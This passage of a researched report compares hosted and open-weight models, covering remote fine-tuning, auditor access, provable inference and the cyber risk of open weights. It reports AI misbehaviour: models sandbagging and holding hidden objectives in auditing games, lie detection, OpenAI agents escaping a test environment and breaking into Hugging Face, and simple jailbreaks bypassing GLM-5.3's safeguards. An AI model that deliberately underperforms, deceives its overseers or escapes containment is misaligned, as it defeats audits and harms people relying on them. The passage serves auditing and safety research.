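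Their defence relies on the backward calculation being linear, which means that the result for the sum of two gradients is the sum of their separate results. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1). The customer picks some large random noise, such as (50, −20), and sends (53, −19) to one server and (−47, 21) to another. Neither gradient reveals much on its own, but the average of the two servers' results is exactly the result for (3, 1). This fails if the servers share what they receive. With a single server, the customer can send several random-looking gradients and combine the results using secret multipliers. Each extra request repeats the backward calculation and, in the running example, adds another 168 MB. The provider can still see the texts.

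The L-shaped method has a weakness when the provider also developed the model. It hides the correct tokens by sending their vectors, on the assumption that the server doesn't have the table needed to look them up, but the model's developer does have it. In Geng and colleagues' own check, comparing each vector with the whole table recovered the right token 99.5% of the time for a Llama model and 94% for a Qwen model. They suggest that the customer could scramble the vectors with a secret transformation, but the same token would always produce the same scrambled vector, so common words would still stand out by how often they appear. They don't address leakage from the activations, which they describe as a problem for all split training.

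Cryptography could in principle hide both the customer's data and the provider's weights. Secret sharing splits each number into random-looking parts, so that 7 might become 103 and −96, and gives each part to a different computer. The computers can add these numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token. *PriFFT* (2025) uses secret sharing to protect both the weights and the users' updates during fine-tuning. It treats the extra communication and computation as the main obstacle and offers ways to reduce them. For now, customers who want to keep their data secret from the provider have to either accept some leakage or use a much slower method.

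### One byte per step, for those who already have the model

Some training methods need almost no network traffic, but they don't fit this case because they assume everyone already has a copy of the model. They were designed to let many people train a shared model without pooling their data.

The simplest way to save traffic is to stop exchanging gradients. Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (*lo-fi*, 2022) let each machine tune its own copy of the model and averaged the copies once at the end. This matched the usual method for language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. In the running example, each machine would send 140 GB once instead of at every step. The benefit depends on the connection being slow. On a fast cluster, Wortsman and colleagues found that sending gradients while calculating the next ones already reduced the slowdown from about 50% to under 10%.

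Zelikman and colleagues reduced each message to one byte by using shared random numbers. Computers calculate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two computers with the same seed get the same numbers. One machine uses a seed to generate a random direction, with one number per weight. It measures how fast the error changes along that direction, using the two-point estimate described earlier, and sends only that rate. The others generate the same direction from the same seed and move their own copies of the weights along it by an amount calculated from the rate.

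They tested this on a model with 6.7 billion weights. They estimated that four machines exchanging full gradients would have had to send about 250 terabytes, though they call that a very naive comparison. Such small messages slow learning, because one byte describes a single direction out of billions. The team ran 16,000 steps, 2.5 times as many as for ordinary training.

A machine that joins late also has to repeat every step it missed. With 50 participants each taking 200 steps per round, that is 300,000 steps after 30 rounds. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, estimate that repeating them would take more than 60 hours on an Apple laptop chip, even for a 3-billion-weight model. They instead reuse a limited set of seeds, so a latecomer can combine all the steps that share a seed. If one seed has produced rates of 0.5 and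 −0.2, the latecomer adds them and moves 0.3 along that seed's direction once. With this method, each round uses under 18 kilobytes of traffic per participant.

These methods don't keep the weights secret from participants. In Qin and colleagues' system, every participant holds the pretrained model and the server stores no weights, which is the opposite of hosting. Only someone with a copy of the weights can apply a message such as "move 0.3 along direction 17", and calculating the 0.3 requires running the model with altered weights. A provider could run the altered model itself and ask the customer only for the resulting errors, but it would gain little by estimating the gradient this way, because a provider that holds the weights can usually calculate the exact gradient with one backward pass.

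### Leaving the gradients on the server

As the last row of the first table suggests, it is simpler to send the text and leave the gradients where they are. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has sold such a service, Tinker, since October 2025.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists the service's four basic commands: generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the result. The customer writes the program that decides which examples to use, in what order, and when to stop. This program can run on an ordinary computer because the company's machines do the heavy calculations. The service trains only adapters, for a choice of models with between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

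Customers can even use their own formula for the error without sending it to the server, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains. The server calculates $\ell_i$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each target token $i$, and sends these numbers to the customer. The customer's computer works out the error $L$ and how fast it changes with each $\ell_i$, then returns one number per token. The server uses these numbers to calculate the gradient for the adapter weights $\theta$:

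$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The customer can compute the first factor without the model, then send it to the server, which can compute the second without knowing the error formula. For example, suppose the error is the sum of the squares of the $\ell_i$, and two tokens have values of −1 and −2. The customer returns −2 and −4, and the server multiplies each by that token's second factor and adds the results. The sum is exactly the gradient the customer would have computed if they held the weights.

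In the running example, the text takes up 66 kB, and the numbers take up 33 kB in each direction. The total is 131 kB, about a millionth of the size of the full gradient, and takes a millisecond to send. Fireworks AI, another company that rents out computing for AI, offers the same arrangement.

The delay comes from Tinker's shared machines, which train many customers' adapters in fixed cycles. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Async and Futures*, a cycle takes about ten seconds, and a request that isn't waiting when a cycle starts misses it. At one step per cycle, 1,000 steps take 2.8 hours, of which the network accounts for about a second. A custom error formula needs an extra pass through the model, so it takes 1.5 times as much computing and up to three times as long.

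Data charges hardly matter either. Cloud companies commonly charge for data that leaves their data centres but not for data that enters. At an assumed price of $0.10 per gigabyte, sending the full gradient to a customer 1,000 times would cost $14,000. Eight chips sitting idle for the 13 days of transfer would add about $10,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Sending the adapter's gradient 1,000 times would cost $8.40. With Tinker's method, the outgoing numbers for 1,000 steps would cost less than a cent.

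This convenience reduces customers' privacy, because the server has to read their training text. Thinking Machines Lab says that customers own their content and that the company never trains on it. Customers can't check these promises the way they could check that a file never left their own computer.

Most of the models on Tinker have open weights, so the service saves customers from running the hardware but doesn't keep those weights secret. But it has also worked with a closed model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model on 5 November. Customers could fine-tune it on Tinker immediately, while the company kept the weights closed until outside safety tests were complete and planned to release them the following week.

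A provider that wanted to keep a model closed permanently would have to be more careful about what it returned. Custom error formulas need token probabilities, which customers have used to recover a model's last layer. The provider could instead offer a fixed menu of formulas and report only the average error over many tokens. It would also need to screen both the texts and the numbers that customers send back, because the sign of those numbers determines whether an example teaches the model to write something or to avoid writing it.

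### When traffic is the obstacle, and when secrecy is

Traffic is a real obstacle when several parties want to train all of a model's weights together but won't share their data. Five hospitals with copies of the 70-billion-weight model and ordinary office lines would need at least 19 minutes per step to exchange full gradients. Because they wouldn't need to hide the weights from each other, they could solve most of this traffic problem by using adapters, averaging their copies at the end, or using shared random numbers.

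Customers who don't trust the provider with their text could use split training, which would keep them waiting for hours rather than weeks. A connection ten times as fast would cut the wait to minutes, but it would carry the same activations, and the provider could still try to turn them back into text. Shi and colleagues also suggest running both halves of the model on one machine, with special hardware to keep them apart, so that the data never has to cross the internet.

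Network traffic is not a problem when customers send text, as users of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning have always done. A customer with 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each has to upload only about 4 MB, less than many photographs. A provider that refuses to let such a customer train its model must therefore have reasons other than traffic. OpenAI is closing its service even though the uploads are this small.

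## What do outside auditors and researchers lose, and what can be given back?

A provider that keeps a model on its servers also decides how closely outsiders can examine it. Anyone can send a hosted model prompts and judge the answers, which is enough for some questions. But outsiders can't use gradients to search for failures, read the activations or retrain the model to see what it can do, and they can't be sure that the public gets the model they tested. Providers could offer much of this access and assurance without releasing the weights, but so far they do so rarely and on terms they set themselves.

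### What prompts can't show

Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in a million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Real auditors choose prompts they think might cause trouble, which improves their chances, but only for the failures they have thought of.

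An auditor with gradients can search for failures the way attackers search for jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues point out that such searches find unintelligible strings that human testers would almost certainly miss. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly instead of going through a prompt. If the model still behaves well, that gives some assurance about prompts nobody has tried. Misbehavior is harder to interpret, because it might be that no real prompt could produce those activations.

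Reading a model's activations can help auditors rule out a problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Comparing its answers to liberals and conservatives can reveal flattery but can't show that it never happens. If a classifier trained on the activations can't tell whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably has nothing to base the flattery on, though a better classifier might still detect the user's politics.

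Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't display, so auditors can use it to learn what a thief or a fine-tuning customer could get the model to do. It can also expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Testing a limited number of prompts can prove that a failure exists but can't rule out others. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. That difference would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights, because they could run the model without the filter.

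They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. These show auditors where to look, and a company can share many of them without exposing the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box audits because they work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and accepts that some audits need more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem. Black-box audits also show behaviour in practice only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else.

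For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety papers and interviewed researchers to find out what kinds of model access they use. Most tests of what models can do required only the models' outputs, preferably after fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, often required reading and changing the model's activations. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that only the strongest models show. Others could run an experiment but not explain the result, because they didn't know how the developer had trained the model.

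Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would give trusted researchers five things beyond ordinary access: more information about the model, logits and a choice of sampling methods, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of related models to compare. OpenAI has since restricted at least two of these. It removed token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra and is closing self-serve fine-tuning.

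Too much access also does harm. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warn that publishing weights makes them permanently available worldwide, and that showing people more of a model's reasoning might help them bypass its safeguards. Too little access delays safety research, possibly during the years when models are still safe enough to study freely. It also leaves some groups worse off, such as speakers of less common languages who need fine-tuning to make a model useful. Kembery and colleagues think nobody has enough evidence to judge well how much access to give. They want evaluators to test each model under several kinds of access and measure how much each kind adds to the model's dangers.

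### What deeper access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from deeper access compared with more data or more computing power. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the information each received.

One task was to spot lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

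| What the auditor sees | 100 example conversations | 3,000 example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities at most | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the activations of the last hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to activations and 100 examples did slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no activations. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A provider could therefore give this kind of auditor most of the benefit by sharing activations from that layer alone.

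However, the detectors had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on lies of the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by changing its answer under pressure, extra access made the detectors worse, and for two of the models they ended up no better than guessing. Auditors don't know in advance what form deception will take, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how the detectors would perform in an audit.

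Deeper access helped much less with measuring fairness. In estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups, it reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more data could reduce it by up to 0.10. This makes sense because the estimate compares the classifier's average outputs for each group, and the auditor can already see those outputs. Regulators checking a hiring tool for bias may therefore benefit more from asking for extra queries than for access to activations.

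These experiments don't cover gradients or fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested fine-tuning as one of ten detection methods. One team built five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. Using prompts and classifiers that read the activations, the second team judged only one model correctly. Once it could also fine-tune the models, it judged two correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling all five honest.

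*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that fine-tuning on a single correct answer consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Auditors can therefore use this method with more confidence to measure a model's capabilities than to detect deception.

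Goyal and colleagues cite another game with a clearer result, in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective and a team limited to an API did not. The training data may have helped as much as the weights. Together, the studies support giving auditors deeper access, but they also show that auditors with good access to a model's internals can still miss what they are looking for.

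### Sending the analysis to the provider

An auditor can write a program and have the provider run it on the real model, as Shevlane suggested. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor first gets full access to a mock model and mock data, tests the program on those, and then submits it. The auditor receives only the results.

What leaks depends on what the program returns. An auditor who received the last hidden vector and the complete logits for enough tokens could use ordinary algebra to work out the model's whole last layer. For a model with 8,192 hidden numbers, four texts of 2,048 tokens could be enough. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built needed much less data. They averaged a layer's activations over each reply and compressed the average to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, 3,000 replies come to 1.5 MB. The raw activations for 3,000 replies of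 500 tokens would come to 25 GB, and collecting them would take two years under the quota of 1 GB a month that RAND suggests for a company's own researchers.

Auditors and researchers mainly lose time, because the provider's staff have to read each program before running it, and an auditor who sees something surprising has to submit another one. The provider also decides which requests to refuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a provider objects to a request, since otherwise the provider could call any awkward test a security risk.

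### Remote access to internals

A remote research service shortens this cycle by accepting many small programs automatically. One example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which is led by Northeastern University, funded by the US National Science Foundation, and used through a free programming library called NNsight. A researcher writes code as if the model were on their own computer. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's server. The server runs the model, pauses at the layers named in the list to read or change the activations, and returns the values the researcher asked to keep.

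NDIF hosts open-weight models, so it has no weights to keep secret, but it saves researchers from having to buy the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, with the longest input it accepts, takes 12 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 before servers. Few university groups can afford that.

A closed provider could build a stricter version of this service for its own models. It would have to allow only approved operations, limit how much data is returned, and watch for series of queries that together reveal the weights. Each restriction would also rule out some legitimate experiments. The service would occupy chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, and the provider would decide who could use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outsiders' access to the internals of leading models was still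 very limited and depended on the developer's discretion.

### Vetted research accounts

A cheaper option is for the provider to verify researchers' identities and then give them access to things it withholds from the public, such as token probabilities, old versions of the model, or a version without filters. The provider could also promise not to ban their accounts for suspicious prompts, since testing for jailbreaks looks much like an attack.

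A stolen account would give the thief the same privileges. Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reported that someone stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case.

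The provider chooses the researchers, so it could favour those it expects to be friendly. An independent panel could choose them instead, and the provider could object only on security grounds.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can encrypt the data they are working on, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a statement of exactly which program it is running. An auditor and a provider could both approve a test program, then the auditor would send it the secret questions and the provider would send it the weights, both encrypted. The program would release only the score. Unlike in the other arrangements, the provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

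Nvidia has supported this since the H100, and the slowdown for large models is usually small. Physical access is the harder problem. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract signing keys from the secure hardware in servers. Whoever holds the machine could try such an attack. If the provider holds it, the weights are fairly safe, but the auditor's questions are less safe. If the auditor or a third party holds it, there is one more place the weights could leak from. Both sides must approve each test, which protects both but gives the provider a veto.

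### Proving which model answered

An audit is of little use if the company then sells a different model. Goyal and colleagues tested a related trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor that saw only a small classifier's yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Access to the logits and every hidden layer raised the auditor's average score from 0.50 to about 0.69, which is still unreliable.

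Cryptography could give a firmer answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and prove that this model produced a given answer. The proofs are of a type that can convince a checker without revealing the model's weights.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving which model produced an answer takes 70 to 95 times the normal computation. That makes proving every answer impractical, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random afterwards. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the total computation. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. These proofs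 don't show whether the model is safe.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company can also bring evaluators into its offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear site visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The evaluators could in theory pass on what they learn, but Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

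METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the best recent example. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The study therefore took a little over half a year of one person's time, which is a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

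METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders would have struggled to show this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone are also consistent with a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation hard to believe.

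The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

The public learned much less than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers know that METR found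 no obvious obstacle to further acceleration but can't check its reasoning.

Even so, the evaluators could compare what Anthropic said in public with what it said in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a criticism that nobody outside the company could have made from the public report alone.

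Outside audits don't always involve heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, which probably exposes fewer trade secrets than explaining how fast research is going.

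An investigation can also be too narrow from the start. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

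In October, Anthropic began a longer arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Tests are difficult to repeat when only six outsiders can see the system.

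Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR refuses payment, which helps it stay financially independent. But unless the law gives evaluators a right of access, they also depend on the company to invite them back, and they could lose access if they criticise it too sharply.

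## Does withholding still help when similar weights can be downloaded?

By late 2026, anyone can download models that are only months behind the ones companies keep on their servers. Researchers can study these models without a company's permission, but attackers can use them too. If an open-weight model already gives attackers nearly the same abilities, a company that keeps its own weights private may be protecting the public less than it seems.

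### The extra risk from one more release

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
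3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, compared with older tools or with a hosted model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They rated one of the six, an account of cyberattack risks by Seger and others (2023), as giving no evidence of marginal risk. They acknowledge that an incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion.

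Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws. The attackers could be anyone from a lone hacker to a state. Attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools, pay outsiders to report bugs, and add layers of protection so that one flaw was not enough for an attack to succeed. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

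The evidence at the fourth step is now stronger. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They imitated an unsophisticated hacker and used security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have stolen a file from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on experiments and preparation. They spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser without success.

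This was a demonstration, and some attackers could already have done the same. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without advanced models. But turning an unreleased fix into a working attack used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The added risk is therefore probably small from a state agency and larger from a criminal group with some money but few experts.

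Comparing GLM-5.3 with a hosted model is harder, because hosts differ in how well they guard against misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Its authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the comparison favours their own product. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and none of the providers' safeguards interfered. Running a model on a server therefore doesn't reduce the risk unless the provider recognises misuse and stops it. That is difficult because most bug hunting is legitimate, and Ament and colleagues had described their work as a security exercise.

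At the sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would still have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. A company can help maintain this advantage by giving defenders early access to its strongest model while withholding it from the public. How long the advantage lasts depends on how far behind open-weight models are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

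Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from the first public release of a closed model that scored at least as well on a general index of ability to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day and falls only when someone releases a better open model. None had appeared by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

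The lag in hacking ability looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index built by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the top open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, had a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference may come from timing, since Barry published this figure before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Ament and colleagues note that this model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, based on early benchmark data, so the gap may have narrowed since. Closed models had also improved unusually fast at hacking that spring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

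The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up can affect the measured lag as much as the subject does. Suppose the best closed model scored 150 from January, 153 from March and 156 from June, and the best open model scores 152 on 1 August. Under Raschka's rule, the lag is five months, because the first closed model to score at least 152 came out in March. But the difference between 152 and 153 may be due to chance. If so, one could count the open model as matching every closed model released before June, which makes the lag two months.

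For its general index, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Under this more generous rule, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

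Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. It also warns that companies don't always release their best models, so any estimate based on public models may understate the gap.

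AISI avoided one of these problems by running its own tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where models had to carry out a long attack by themselves, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer such networks and none has active defenders. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate, from Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks.

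| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, testing GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
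| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |

A lag of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a person, and finds that the length of task AI models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long.

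It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months, while Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the downward trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date, but found almost no trend in an average of 18 benchmarks, where the lag stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's index still showed a lag of 93 days.

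### What can defenders do with a few months?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Under its Project Glasswing, selected organisations used the model to look for flaws in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had access to similar models. Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested the model's safety and gave selected security partners controlled access.

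Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them, and the figure from Fasano and colleagues is for flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Suppose maintainers had fixed only 400 of 10,000 flaws by the time a similar open-weight model appeared. Attackers could then use that model to look for the other 9,600, and the head start would have achieved little.

The speed of repair determines how much a longer head start is worth. If maintainers fix a share $r$ of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed $1-(1-r)^d$ of them after $d$ months:

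| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Fixed after 3 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% |
| 30% | 66% | 92% |

If repairs proceed at 1% a month, four extra months add little. At 10%, they raise the total repaired from about a quarter to about half. Where repairs are slow, a company that wants its restrictions to protect people could do more by paying for repairs than by withholding a model a little longer.

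The Firefox experiments show that publishing a fix before it reaches users can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them.

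Critics of restricted access think the delay is no longer worth much. Uren (2026) wrote in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had caught up, which was too strong given the lags measured since then. Uren was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from attackers. If so, organisations have to improve their defences whatever the AI companies do, and restrictions postpone the problem by months while customers do without custom training, private use and a model that stays the same.

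Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues advanced defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not just to those chosen by a few companies. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this view, but it also reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Anthropic might never have invited a volunteer who maintains one of those projects.

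Each head start is short, as critics say, but companies can create a new one with every model. As long as downloadable models lag by about six months, attackers who depend on them are using abilities that defenders could have had six months earlier. This benefit lasts as long as the drawbacks for users do, and it is worth having if defenders get the early access and can fix most of the flaws they find.

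### When answers shorten the lag

Rivals can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, which can shorten the provider's lead even if its weights stay secret. Suppose an open-weight developer would need seven months to match the hosted model on its own, but four with the help of that model's answers. If software maintainers fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they would have fixed 34% of them after four months, compared with 52% after seven. By this measure, distillation would remove over a third of the benefit of withholding the weights.

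The size of this effect depends on how well a distilled model matches the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026, which says that distilled models don't reach the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. The larger lag on private tests fits that description, although a developer could also get this result by training for public tests without distilling anything. Lebovic thinks the memorandum's claim was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

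Limiting who can use a model, as well as withholding its weights, protects against distillation better than ordinary hosting does. When only vetted defenders have access, a rival has far fewer opportunities to collect the model's outputs. The drawback is that no one outside that group can use the model. A provider that opens a model to the public has to rely on detecting distillers, which creates problems for honest customers.

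### What people gain from open weights

Kapoor and colleagues warn that the marginal-risk test is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It covers only harm, so it can't show whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks, or what people lose when a developer keeps a model private.

Some of those benefits come from having a local copy, which keeps data private and doesn't change without notice. Researchers can also study a version without safety filters, which some simulations of human behaviour require, according to Kapoor and colleagues. AISI warns about the misuse of open models but needs model weights for part of its own safety research.

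Open models also put pressure on prices. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. The price difference can be much larger. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Attackers can also save this money, so a cheaper model can add to the risk even if it is no more capable.

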